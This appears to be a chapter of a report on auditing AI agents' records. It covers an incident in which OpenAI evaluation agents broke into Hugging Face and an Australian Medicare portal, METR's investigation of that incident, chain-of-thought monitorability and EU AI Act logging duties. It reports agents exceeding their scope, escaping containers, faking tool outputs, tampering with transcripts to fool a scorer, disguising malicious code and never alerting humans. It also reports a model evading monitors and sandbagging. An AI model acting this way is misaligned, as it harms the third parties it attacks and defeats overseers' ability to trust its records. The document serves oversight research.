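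On **20 July**, responders examined files that agents had stored in an account at a third company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. The files contained Hugging Face credentials, so OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke those credentials. Hugging Face replied that an attacker had taken two of them and that it had already replaced those two. Its investigators had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account. Both companies now realised they were probably investigating the same event.

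**21 July.** OpenAI (2026) announced publicly that its models were responsible.

The matching credentials alone would have been weak evidence, because agents had found many of the credentials they used on the public internet, where another attacker could have found them too. The server address pointed directly to OpenAI, and the shared storage account made a coincidence very unlikely. OpenAI then confirmed the link from its own records, even though doing so was against its interest.

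Luck also played a part. A later attack on OpenAI's own systems triggered OpenAI's monitoring, and responders found the link to Hugging Face while cleaning up. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, Hugging Face might have waited much longer for an answer.

### Where the two accounts differ

| Question | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| When did it begin? | First recovered action on 9 July, 02:28 UTC | First outside website reached on 8 July, 00:06 UTC |
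| Who acted? | An autonomous agent driven by several OpenAI models | Many agents in separate test runs, using two models |
| What private data did they reach? | Five customers' datasets linked to the benchmarks | Selected rows and archives, including a 731 MB CyberGym file |
| Who noticed? | Its own monitoring flagged the intrusion | In July, its security team found the activity; in August, the alert concerned separate activity |

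Most of these differences come from what each company could see. Hugging Face couldn't observe what happened inside OpenAI's sandbox, so its timeline starts later. It also saw many agents sharing the same tools and base, which would look much like one attacker from outside. An investigator would need OpenAI's records to find out which test run had taken a particular file.

The last row is different because OpenAI's later account changes the impression its July statement gave. A reader of that statement could easily conclude that OpenAI had caught the attack on Hugging Face by itself.

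Hugging Face also had to correct its account of how long the campaign lasted and its description of the datasets, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. On 30 July, Hugging Face clarified that ExploitGym's maintainers had taken no part in OpenAI's use of the benchmark, and that an unknown third party had set up the application at Modal and labelled it CyberGym. The label had been in the evidence from the start but didn't identify who ran the machine.

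### An Australian portal and a record nobody had read

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within days. In a case from June, the access came to light only because OpenAI reviewed old records; the victim had not noticed it.

An internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It first failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on documents released to parliament, puts the break-in between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian eastern time. Other accounts give 18 June, which was still the date in UTC.

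The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that the model reached four Australian government systems in all.

| Date | What happened | Days since the access |
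|---|---|---|
| 18 June (UTC) | Agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has documented the access internally by this date | 55 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 84 |
| 11 September | The agency reads the email | 85 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 89 |
| 24 September | Reports of the government's announcement appear | 98 |

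After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began a review that Information Age says covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and it found the access during that review. The evidence had therefore existed for almost two months before anyone at OpenAI recognised it. OpenAI then took four weeks to tell the government, and did so by emailing an inbox that the agency checked once a day. OpenAI has since said that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

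Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted the investigation to examine why government systems had missed the breach. Services Australia could confirm the vulnerability by testing the portal, but at first it had to rely on OpenAI's account of how the agent had used the vulnerability in June.

### What a signed ledger would have changed

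The following is inference from the published facts, not a finding by either company. Suppose OpenAI had kept a signed, hash-chained ledger of its agents' external actions and regularly sent checkpoints to an outside party.

The ledger would have improved integrity most for people outside OpenAI, who now have to take OpenAI's word that its models' tampering never reached the important logs and that OpenAI preserved Artifactory's contents on 5 July. If those contents were in the ledger, anyone with a checkpoint from that day could check that OpenAI's copy hadn't changed. The agents were also getting close to systems that a recorder might depend on. On 19 July they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool. If they had then taken over the recorder, they could have falsified new entries, but any change to earlier ones would have contradicted the checkpoints.

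If the ledger had recorded the commands that agents sent to the Modal machine, investigators could have compared the number of commands in it with the number Hugging Face recovered, and would know whether they were missing a handful or thousands. The ledger would not have protected the logs on the machine itself.

Signed records would have been of limited help in attributing the attack. On 16 July, Hugging Face didn't know that OpenAI was involved, so it couldn't have asked for OpenAI's ledger. Signed web requests probably wouldn't have revealed OpenAI's involvement, because the attack came from a Modal customer's machine, and agents already evading OpenAI's controls could have sent unsigned requests.

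OpenAI could have searched the ledger itself, though. By 16 July it knew that its agents had recently escaped their restrictions, and Hugging Face had just announced an intrusion by an unidentified AI system. A search for actions involving Hugging Face over the previous week might have identified the source that day, four days before the credentials did. OpenAI may not have needed a signed ledger for this. Its August report gives times to the minute for many of the agents' actions at Hugging Face. Some of those times may come from Hugging Face's logs, but OpenAI probably had enough in its own records to find the connection.

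Fixed fields would have made the log faster to read, as the search tests on the Agent Flight Recorder suggest, because an investigator could have searched for every action on a particular server or with a particular credential. Signatures and hashes would not have sped this up. A recorder placed between the model and its tools might also have captured commands before the agents encrypted them, which would have saved Hugging Face some of the work of deciphering them. The entries would still have contained real attack commands, so hosted models might have refused to process them too.

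The ledger would have been weakest on actions outside the path it recorded, which made up much of the attack. A recorder limited to approved tool calls would have logged the agents' permitted requests to Artifactory, but it could have missed that some of them made Artifactory fetch pages from the internet. Later, the agents left a script running on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new commands every five seconds and uploaded the results. OpenAI's ledger might have contained the commands, but only Hugging Face's logs could show what each server did with them.

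Recording the model's traffic would have covered more, because an agent's command starts as text the model writes, whichever route it then takes. In the Hearsay experiments, the model provider's copy of that text served as a check on the operator. Here OpenAI was both provider and operator, so its copy would not have been independent evidence unless an outsider already held checkpoints of it.

A June ledger entry about the Medicare portal would have helped only if somebody had read it, or if a program had raised an alarm when an agent changed something on a government server. It wouldn't have made OpenAI report the access sooner once the company knew. It could have strengthened the supporting evidence that OpenAI offered Services Australia in its email, because the agency could have checked that the entries were unchanged since June. But the agency would still have had to trust OpenAI to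 hand over every entry about the portal.

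## Why an agent acted, and how much of that its records show

Suppose two agents keep the stock records at two branches of a company. Yesterday each mistakenly changed a count of 400 boxes to 40. Today each agent's ledger gains the same three entries.

| Entry | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read: list the folder | stock.csv and stock_copy.csv, both 48 KB |
| 2 | Read: open the first 20 lines of each file | The lines match |
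| 3 | Write: delete stock_copy.csv | File deleted |

The copy still held the correct count, further down than either agent had read. One agent thought the file was a duplicate and was tidying up. The other had noticed its own mistake and deleted the only file that would have exposed it.

Both ledgers are unaltered, complete and true. Zhao and colleagues' argument applies here too, because a rule based only on the entries must give both agents the same verdict. But the company needs to respond differently to each. It could fix the first agent by making it compare whole files before deleting one, but it should probably stop using the second.

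### Reasoning text, reruns and activations

The easiest further evidence to collect is the chain of thought, because the model has already written it and keeping it takes little more than storage. "Same size, same opening lines, must be a duplicate" would point to a mistake, and "the copy still shows 400" would point to concealment. But the chain of thought can contain confidential data, and providers of closed models often pass on only a summary. The Agent Flight Recorder leaves the chain of thought out. The text may also not give the real reason for the action.

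An investigator can instead rerun each agent, changing one fact at a time. This table uses invented figures for an unusually clear case, with 100 reruns of each version.

| Version of the task | Mistaken agent deletes the copy | Concealing agent deletes the copy |
|---|---|---|
| As it happened | 80 | 80 |
| A full comparison shows that the files differ | 4 | 77 |
| Somebody has already corrected the count | 79 | 6 |

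This takes hundreds of runs, access to the same model, and a safe copy of the folder for the agents to work in. It also measures only a tendency. If both agents use the same model with the same instructions, chance variation in the generated text may have led one to the innocent reason and the other to the guilty one. Reruns would then produce both reasons, and the investigator still wouldn't know which one was behind a particular deletion.

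The remaining source is the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads and writes. They come from the computation that produced the deletion, so they could in principle reveal a reason missing from the text. Reading them requires the model's weights and specialists who can interpret the results.

### What METR could read

METR faced the same problem when it investigated the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw chains of thought and a copy of the main message board, where agents had left more than 70,000 messages and files for one another.

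To check how complete the transcripts were, METR picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. It found the exact action for 93 and a likely author for six more. It concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board.

One agent's behaviour resembles the example of the deleted file. The agents wanted to know how the benchmark's scorer, the program that graded their work, would check their answers. Agent 49903 proposed planting a "trip-wire", a script that would report on the scorer after an agent had submitted its work and stopped running. It set one up for itself, then deleted it minutes before submitting. In a ledger, this would look like destroying evidence before an inspection. The agent's reasoning gives a more ordinary explanation. It put the risk of spoiling its own task at more than 10 per cent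 and thought the other agents had little left to learn from the experiment.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

Hugging Face had inferred from its logs that the agents were looking for the benchmark's solutions. METR, which could read their reasoning, concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by a wish to understand the scorer.

The agents broke into another company partly because of an apparently false belief about how OpenAI would grade them. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to generate the "flag", the piece of data that counts as proof of success, for any task. But they had read the benchmark's paper and believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't obtained the flag in the intended way. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI hadn't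 used such a check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed.

METR had a language model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour for new arrivals and tag every reason each agent gave.

| Reason found in the transcript | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its source code or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
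| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program the agent was supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most agents had several reasons, so Hugging Face's inference was more incomplete than wrong. The model also picked a main reason for each agent, which was the scorer for around 60 per cent and solutions or other agents' records for roughly 30 per cent. The researchers had no time to check the tags in detail and say the two main reasons were often hard to separate.

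Even a full transcript can fail to show which reason decided an agent's action. Other agents pressed one called KAM1196A to sacrifice its own attempt in an experiment that might help hundreds of them. In its reasoning, KAM1196A mentions fairness, its earlier promise, the low value of its remaining attempt, the total benefit to the group and a "gut" feeling against going ahead, then decides to honour the promise. Any of these could have tipped the decision, or the model could have listed them after the outcome was settled. METR isn't certain that the agent went through with the experiment.

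### Which findings depended on the reasoning text

METR doesn't sort its findings by type of evidence, but its examples allow a rough division.

| Finding | Main evidence | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Most agents wanted information about the scorer | Reasoning, supported by messages on the board | Probable, from tags that nobody checked in detail |
| Agents knew that the attack was out of scope | Reasoning in a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts | Strong evidence that they often wrote this |
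| They tampered with transcripts to fool the scorer, not people | Reasoning | True of every case METR saw |
| No agent alerted a human, and very few considered it | Actions for the first part, reasoning for the second | 3 to 6 agents considered it, in a search of all transcripts |
| Agents faked some tool calls | Recorded outputs, preparatory steps and reasoning | At least 96 transcripts, probably more |

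The second finding would matter most in a dispute over blame. One agent wrote "The user only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra". Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope but decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. From the actions alone, an investigator could not have ruled out that these agents thought the attack was part of the test.

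The ledger also doesn't show whether an agent that didn't report the attack to humans had considered doing so. One of the few that did consider it reasoned that it wasn't its task to report exposed credentials.

The messages on the board are a partial exception, because sending a message is an external action that a ledger could record. The agents often gave a purpose in their messages, so a complete ledger with the text of every message would have shown much of what they were trying to do together, though less of what each one thought about it.

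The agents' reasoning also exposed faked actions. Some agents had learned to break out of the container they ran in and interfere with the program that carried out their tool calls. In one transcript, the agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL" and then pause, but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST" and there was no pause. In its next piece of reasoning, the agent welcomes this as a successful test. A ledger that relied on that program would have recorded a command that never ran. The transcripts still showed the steps the agents took to prepare the fake, and every fake that METR found was a small, obvious test, though METR can't rule out subtler ones.

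### How far to trust METR's reading

There is some reason to think the agents' reasoning was candid. They worked hard to falsify the record of their actions but showed no sign of doctoring their reasoning. One wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" METR suggests this difference may arise because OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their chains of thought. A search of all the transcripts found no agent planning to manipulate its reasoning to fool the scorer, but an agent that did this well might not have written down its plan.

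The reading of the transcripts is less reliable. Many were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), so the team relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, which used about $400,000 worth of computing credits. Instances of that model made up about 5 per cent of the attackers, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case an attacker used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under the title "Draft: CI diagnostics". The model's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Asked to review the case, a second instance wrote that the first might have made the behaviour sound too serious, since the other agents had approved the plan. The action is better evidence of deception here than any of the reasoning about it, because the false title's only obvious purpose was to make the code look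 harmless.

OpenAI allowed METR to publish only thirty raw passages of reasoning. METR had to paraphrase the rest, and readers can't verify those paraphrases. METR itself was unsure what some of the passages meant.

The largest gap was that METR could not query the unreleased OpenAI model that drove about 95 per cent of the agents. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated the model, encrypted it and closed it to researchers. Commenters under the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, objected that this seemed to rule out ablation experiments, in which researchers remove one element of a situation and see whether the behaviour changes. Such an experiment could have tested the main conclusion. For example, researchers could have told fresh copies of the model that nobody would read their transcripts. If the copies had then submitted their flags and left Hugging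 Face alone, the explanation based on the scorer would be much stronger.

### Judging from actions, and from actions plus reasoning

Controlled experiments can measure how much reasoning text helps a monitor detect misbehaviour, because the experimenter knows in advance which runs involved it. The monitor, usually another language model, tries to identify those runs once with the reasoning and once without. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) makes this comparison a condition for using reasoning text. If a monitor does about as well from actions alone, companies have less reason to preserve the text.

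*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) gives a formal version. Let Y be the attribute the monitor is looking for, such as whether the agent was hiding something. Let α_CoT be the accuracy of the best possible monitor that sees the chain of thought, and α_Prompt the accuracy of the best possible monitor that sees only the prompt. The uplift from the chain of thought is

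δ = α_CoT − α_Prompt

For a ledger, the more useful baseline is a monitor that is given the prompt and the actions. Suppose a company investigates 100 deletions like those in the example and finds that 90 were mistakes and 10 were concealment. The ledgers are identical, so without the reasoning a monitor does best by classifying every deletion as a mistake. It is right 90 times but misses all 10 cases of concealment. If the reasoning reveals the concealment in six of those cases, and never falsely indicates it in the others, the monitor's accuracy rises to 96 per cent, an uplift of 6 percentage points.

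The monitor still misses four of the ten deliberate deletions. When the reasoning behind a deletion looks innocent, the chance that it was a mistake therefore rises only from 90 per cent to about 96 per cent (90 out of 94). A confession is much stronger evidence than an innocent explanation. Similarly, in METR's findings, an agent's written acknowledgement that it was exceeding its scope is stronger evidence than the absence of any plan to deceive people.

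Much of the experimental work builds on a March 2025 paper by Baker and colleagues. *OwlSight* (2026) cites it for the finding that reasoning traces can expose reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the intended task. The Hugging Face agents were attempting something close to reward hacking. In December 2025, *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, tested a range of models and found that a monitor generally does better when it sees a model's reasoning than when it sees only the actions and answers.

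Seeing more of an agent's reasoning doesn't always help a monitor. *CoT Red-Handed* (Arnav et al., 2025) compared monitors on sabotage tasks. Reading the reasoning helped when the sabotage was hard to see in the output, but when it was obvious, a plausible excuse in the reasoning could mislead a monitor that would otherwise have caught it. Scoring the reasoning and the output separately, then combining the scores, worked better than using either alone. METR's trouble with the "CI diagnostics" case looks like the same weakness.

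*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested models that pass each piece of text through the same layers several times before writing the next token. Some tests put a cue in the prompt, and a monitor had to judge the model's response to it. Monitors that saw only the final answer did much worse than those that saw the reasoning. For one small model, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, the answer-only monitor also got worse on some tasks as the number of loops increased. In several examples, the model's answer became shorter and no longer mentioned the cue, while its reasoning still did. These examples, which were chosen as illustrations, show how a record of outputs can become less informative even when the reasoning hasn't changed much. They don't show that the model was hiding anything.

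### When the text leaves out the reason

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects the reasoning that actually produced the answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes this from monitorability, which only requires that a monitor can use the text to tell whether the model is doing something dangerous, even if the text isn't faithful in every detail. An investigator asking why a file disappeared needs a more faithful chain of thought than a monitor that only has to raise an alarm.

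Chen and colleagues (2025) tested faithfulness in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by asking models the same questions with and without a hint at the answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, so a faithful chain of thought should have said so. In most cases, the chain of thought didn't mention the hint. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) collects examples from leading systems in which the visible reasoning doesn't match the answer or action that follows.

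The best argument for trusting a model's written reasoning applies to difficult actions. If a model can't carry out a complicated plan without writing down the steps, the plan has to appear in the text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) notes that existing tests don't distinguish between a model that needs to write out its reasoning and one that merely tends to. Attacking Hugging Face took days of planning and probably did require written reasoning, but deleting one file doesn't. A model could also decide to hide its mistake without writing about it, so the text is least reliable for the small, quick acts that a ledger most often contains.

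Training can also change what a model's reasoning reveals. If developers penalise a model whenever its reasoning looks bad, it may learn to write more acceptable reasoning while still misbehaving. *Monitorability Is Trainable* lists this direct pressure as one of several causes of degraded monitorability. The paper's training method, which encourages a model to keep distinctions in its reasoning that affect its output, substantially restored monitorability in models where it had been deliberately degraded. An investigator would therefore want to know how a model was trained before relying on its reasoning, and a ledger of the model's actions does not record this.

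### GPT-6 Astra

The chain of thought has become less informative in at least one leading model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, says that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. Astra is also better at controlling what it writes there; the news site Forkast reports scores of 16.1 per cent for Sol and 60.9 per cent for Astra.

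When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in tests without being caught and could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages inside ordinary-looking text, and infers from this that the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning, which would include deleting a file.

OpenAI stresses that these results come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. But *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a LessWrong post, quotes the model's system card as reporting a decrease in monitorability on the standard evaluations too. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, monitors with the full context did significantly worse on Astra than on Sol at most output lengths.

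OpenAI also says Astra is better aligned than Sol and received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. If those flags depended on the reasoning text, part of the improvement could come from Astra writing down less of what a monitor would flag. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond the chain of thought.

The design of future models may make this more urgent. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes safety experts' fear that other companies would copy Astra's looped design and take it further, until models reasoned in a form that people can't read at all. The experts didn't necessarily think the design had made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* had warned in 2025 that models which reason in internal numbers instead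 of words limit what an observer can see, even if nobody trains them to hide anything. A ledger could preserve every word such a model wrote and still contain very little of its reasoning.

### Searching for a hidden objective

Auditing games test whether investigators can find a model's motive when the model doesn't reveal it. One group trains a model to have a secret objective or behaviour, and another group tries to discover it. The first group knows the answer, so it can check the second group's work, whereas nobody could check METR's work this way.

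Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran such a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to pursue whatever it believed the system that scored its answers would reward, including that system's known errors. Four teams then investigated it. The three with the model's weights and training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only send the model questions and read its replies, did not find it.

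With so few teams, the result is at most suggestive, but the difference in access matters for ledgers. The supplier, the bank and most outside auditors have as little access as the fourth team or less, since they may have only the record and no model to question. The successful teams also had the training data, which made it easier to find where the objective had come from, so their success can't be credited to reading activations alone.

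In the later, harder game described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), investigators could not reliably pick out models that were deliberately underperforming. A model trained to imitate a weaker one behaves much like a model that really is weaker. The mistaken and concealing agents pose the same difficulty, because both act as an honest but careless agent would.

These games are also easier than investigating a real incident. The experimenters had deliberately given the model a single objective, which influenced many of its answers. The agent that deleted the stock file may have no lasting objective of concealing errors. It may have concealed an error only once, for a reason that never occurs again.

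### Running the model again

If the exact inputs, weights and settings are on record, an auditor can replay the decision. The auditor gives the same model the same text, including every tool result it had received, and has it compute the next step again. For the stock agent, that text is its instructions, yesterday's work, the folder listing and the 20 lines of each file. If the ledger keeps only hashes of the tool results, the auditor also needs a stored copy of the results.

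At each step, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one using a random number. So the auditor also needs the sampling settings, which control how much the choice can vary, and either the random numbers or the seed that generated them.

Even with all of these, a replay may not produce the same text. Computers round their results, so the order of additions can affect the last digits. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A busy server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the group can change the order in which the server adds numbers.

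Such differences are tiny, but they can change the output when the random number falls close to a boundary. Suppose the original run gave the word "duplicate" a probability of 0.5004, and the software picks that word for any random number below 0.5004. The random number was 0.5002, so the software picked "duplicate". If the replay computes a probability of 0.5001, the same random number selects a different word, and everything the model writes afterwards may also differ. Engineers can prevent much of this by fixing the order of the calculations, though this usually makes the model run more slowly.

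An auditor who wants to inspect the model's activations can avoid the problem by feeding it the recorded text, including the words it wrote, without asking it to write anything new. The model then computes the same activations as it did originally, apart from small rounding differences. This also takes less storage than saving the activations during the run. A model with 100 layers and 10,000 numbers per layer produces a million numbers for each token, or 2 MB at two bytes each, so the activations for a million-token transcript would take up 2 terabytes.

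A replay with changed inputs needs more than the record, because the agent may take an action it didn't take the first time. If it now asks to open the whole file instead of the first 20 lines, the ledger contains no result for that request, and the auditor needs a working copy of the folder. A folder is easy to restore, but nobody could have recreated the systems of Hugging Face, Modal and OpenAI as they were in July.

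### Checking that the recorded model wrote the text

Replay also helps to show whether a record of the reasoning is genuine. Suppose the company's own software stored the agent's chain of thought, and somebody replaced the sentence about hiding the mistake with one about a duplicate. The auditor can run the recorded text through the model to compute each token's probability, then use the original random numbers to work out which token the software should have picked at each step. Rounding can cause a few mismatches when a random number falls near the boundary between two tokens. A whole sentence of mismatches points to an edit or a different model.

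This check works only if the operator could not choose the random seed afterwards. Otherwise it could run the agent repeatedly with different seeds until the model happened to delete the file for an innocent reason, and record that run as the real one. Every token would pass the check. To prevent this, the operator could put a hash of the seed in a ledger entry before the run starts and send an outside party the checkpoint that covers it. The outside party could also contribute to the seed, so that the operator can't find a suitable one in advance.

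There are other ways to verify a model's output. The provider can publish short fingerprints of selected activations, and an auditor who has the weights can recompute them and compare the results, allowing for rounding. A cryptographic proof could show that a particular model produced a particular output without revealing the weights, but such proofs take far more computation than running the model and aren't practical for the largest models. Attested hardware can also work if the whole model runs inside it.

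Outsiders can't do most of this with closed models, because only the provider has the weights. A company that uses such a model could ask the provider to replay a run, but it would have to trust the provider's answer. An auditor could do the work on the provider's premises, as METR did with the transcripts. Providers also withdraw old models, and may do so before a dispute is settled. OpenAI's decision to lock away the model from the July attack may have been sensible for security, but it prevented the experiments that would have tested METR's explanation. A provider could instead let approved investigators run such a model on machines isolated from every network.

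### From activations to a statement about motive

Suppose the auditor has the model's weights and a faithful replay of the moment before the deletion. One common tool is a probe, a small program trained to detect a concept in a model's activations. The auditor could train one on many cases in which the model did or didn't treat two files as duplicates, then apply it to this run. If the probe detects that concept, the model was probably representing the files as duplicates. But the model may also have been representing yesterday's mistake, and the probe doesn't show which of the two led to the deletion.

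The auditor can test that by suppressing the activation pattern associated with the mistake, leaving everything else unchanged, and checking whether the model still chooses to delete the file. If it doesn't, the pattern contributed to the choice. This is stronger evidence than the probe provides, but it depends on having found the right pattern. The pattern might also represent general caution about old files, in which case suppressing it would stop the deletion for a different reason.

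Researchers could at least check these methods against the reasoning text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* suggests testing whether the words a monitor flags as important also stand out in the model's internals. If the text, the reruns and the activations of the stock agent all pointed to concealment, the company would have strong evidence of it. If the text mentioned only a duplicate but the activations pointed to the mistake, the company would have good reason to distrust the text, though it might equally have misread the activations.

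At present, a careful auditor could support a statement such as "information about the earlier mistake affected the decision to delete the file". "The agent deleted the file to avoid being found out" is a stronger claim, because it is true only if the model represented somebody discovering the mistake and chose the deletion to prevent that. The auditor would also have to find that representation and show that the decision depended on it. For a large model in the middle of a long task, no established test can do this reliably enough to settle a dispute.

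## The EU AI Act's logging duty and the draft standards

Most of the agent records in the earlier cases exist because a company chose to keep them. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, will make logging compulsory for AI systems it classes as high-risk. It requires a record of events but not of the model's reasons.

### What Articles 12, 19 and 26 ask for

The Act splits the work between the provider and the deployer. The provider develops the AI system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system, so it is usually the organisation that earlier examples called the operator.

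Article 12 requires providers to build high-risk systems that "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*, online copy). The logs must help identify when a system may present a risk or has changed substantially, and must support the provider's monitoring after sale and the deployer's monitoring during use. Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result.

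For everything else, the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record, as the appliedAI Institute notes. Suppose an agent that screens job applications opens a CV, looks at the applicant's website and emails a rejection. Article 12 doesn't specify whether the log must contain the CV, the address of the web page or the text of the email. The provider has to work that out from the three tasks. An entry that said only "application 4112 rejected" would hardly help anyone notice a risk, but a record of the pages the agent read might, because instructions hidden on a website could have affected the decision.

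Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* explains that Article 19 requires providers to keep logs for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. The European Commission's *Article 26* limits deployers' duty to logs under their control and allows other laws, particularly data-protection law, to set a different period.

The company that runs the underlying language model may be neither the provider nor the deployer of the screening system. In the Hearsay experiments, that company's copy of the model traffic was a useful check on the operator's records, but neither article clearly obliges it to keep one. The provider could ask for a copy by contract. The Act already requires the provider and its suppliers of models and tools to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply.

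Keeping logs for six months would have been enough for the Medicare portal break-in, since OpenAI told the Australian government 84 days after its agent broke in. Outsiders took about eighteen months to notice the first of Fina's faulty certificates in public logs, so six months would have been too short in that case.

The period is also short compared with the time allowed for enforcement. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, directly supervises certain systems, mainly those whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model. It has up to five years after an infringement to fine their operators. A deployer could delete its logs after seven months and still comply with Article 26, leaving the office with little evidence. If the office acts before the logs are deleted, it can order the deployer to keep everything the office needs.

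### Which agents the duty covers, and from when

The Act doesn't mention agents by name. Classification depends on what a system is for, and there are two routes into the high-risk class.

Annex III lists sensitive uses. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement as examples. The list would cover the agent that screens job applications, but normally not one that pays suppliers or repairs code. The logging duty therefore would not have applied to the misdirected payment or the PocketOS deletion.

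Annex I lists EU product laws, such as the one for medical devices. An AI system is also high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the product needs an outside assessment before sale.

A provider can argue that an Annex III system is not high-risk because it doesn't materially influence decisions. Help Net Security doubts this argument would work for an agent that uses tools and acts on the results. Providers can't make the argument for systems that profile people, which probably rules it out for the screening agent. A provider that relies on it must document its assessment and register the system, so the authorities can check.

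The duty for Annex III systems was due to begin on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days before that date and postponed the duty. Its preamble cites delays in producing technical standards and setting up national supervisors.

| System | When the logging duty starts |
|---|---|
| Annex III use | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I product | 2 August 2028 |
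| Already on the market by the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Already on the market and intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The exemption in the third row could cover many agents for years. A provider that sells one copy of a system before December 2027 can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. But agents tend to change quickly, and a provider that replaces the underlying model every few months may soon lose the exemption if a regulator treats the replacement as a significant change.

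The Omnibus left Articles 12, 19 and 26 unchanged, but it may narrow where they apply. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product laws already give equal protection, and it can limit Articles 12 and 19 for those products. The Act's requirements no longer apply directly to machinery, which includes many robots. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements, including for logging, to the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

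### Signatures are not in the text

Article 12 doesn't mention signatures, hash chains, outside timestamps or a log writer independent of the company. Articles 19 and 26 require companies to keep the logs but don't require them to prove that nobody has changed them. A plain text file on the deployer's own server could satisfy all three articles if it recorded the right events and the deployer kept it long enough.

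Companies that sell signed logs have a reason to read more into the law than this. The developer of a signing tool called Asqav wrote the Help Net Security article, and concedes in it that Article 12 doesn't say "tamper-proof". The developer still argues that a log somebody could alter undetected has no value as evidence, and that any tool that follows Asqav's principles (a key the agent doesn't hold, a receipt for every action, and a chain linking the receipts) will satisfy the intent of Article 12.

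Both claims are overstated. Hugging Face reconstructed much of the July attack from ordinary logs. A correctly signed log can still breach Article 12 if it leaves out events that would have revealed a risk. The article's August 2026 deadline is also out of date.

The AI Act's cybersecurity article is another possible source of a tamper-evidence requirement. Under the Omnibus, a system counts as meeting that article if it meets the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which requires products to protect stored data against changes the user hasn't authorised. This could help against an intruder who edits the log, but not against a deployer who edits its own log, because the deployer is the user and can authorise the change.

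The Act relies on inspections and fines to deal with dishonest companies. For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can enter business premises, copy records and question staff, and it can fine a company for giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. But a fine for a doctored log deters only companies that expect somebody to notice the change. An inspector who already held a checkpoint of the log could detect the change without needing a witness.

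### ISO/IEC 24970 and prEN 18229-1

Technical standards could fill in what Article 12 leaves open. If the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows it gets a presumption of conformity: authorities assume the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Two draft standards deal with logging, the international ISO/IEC 24970 and the European prEN 18229-1. In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) describes the international draft as the technical foundation and the European one as the link to the Act.

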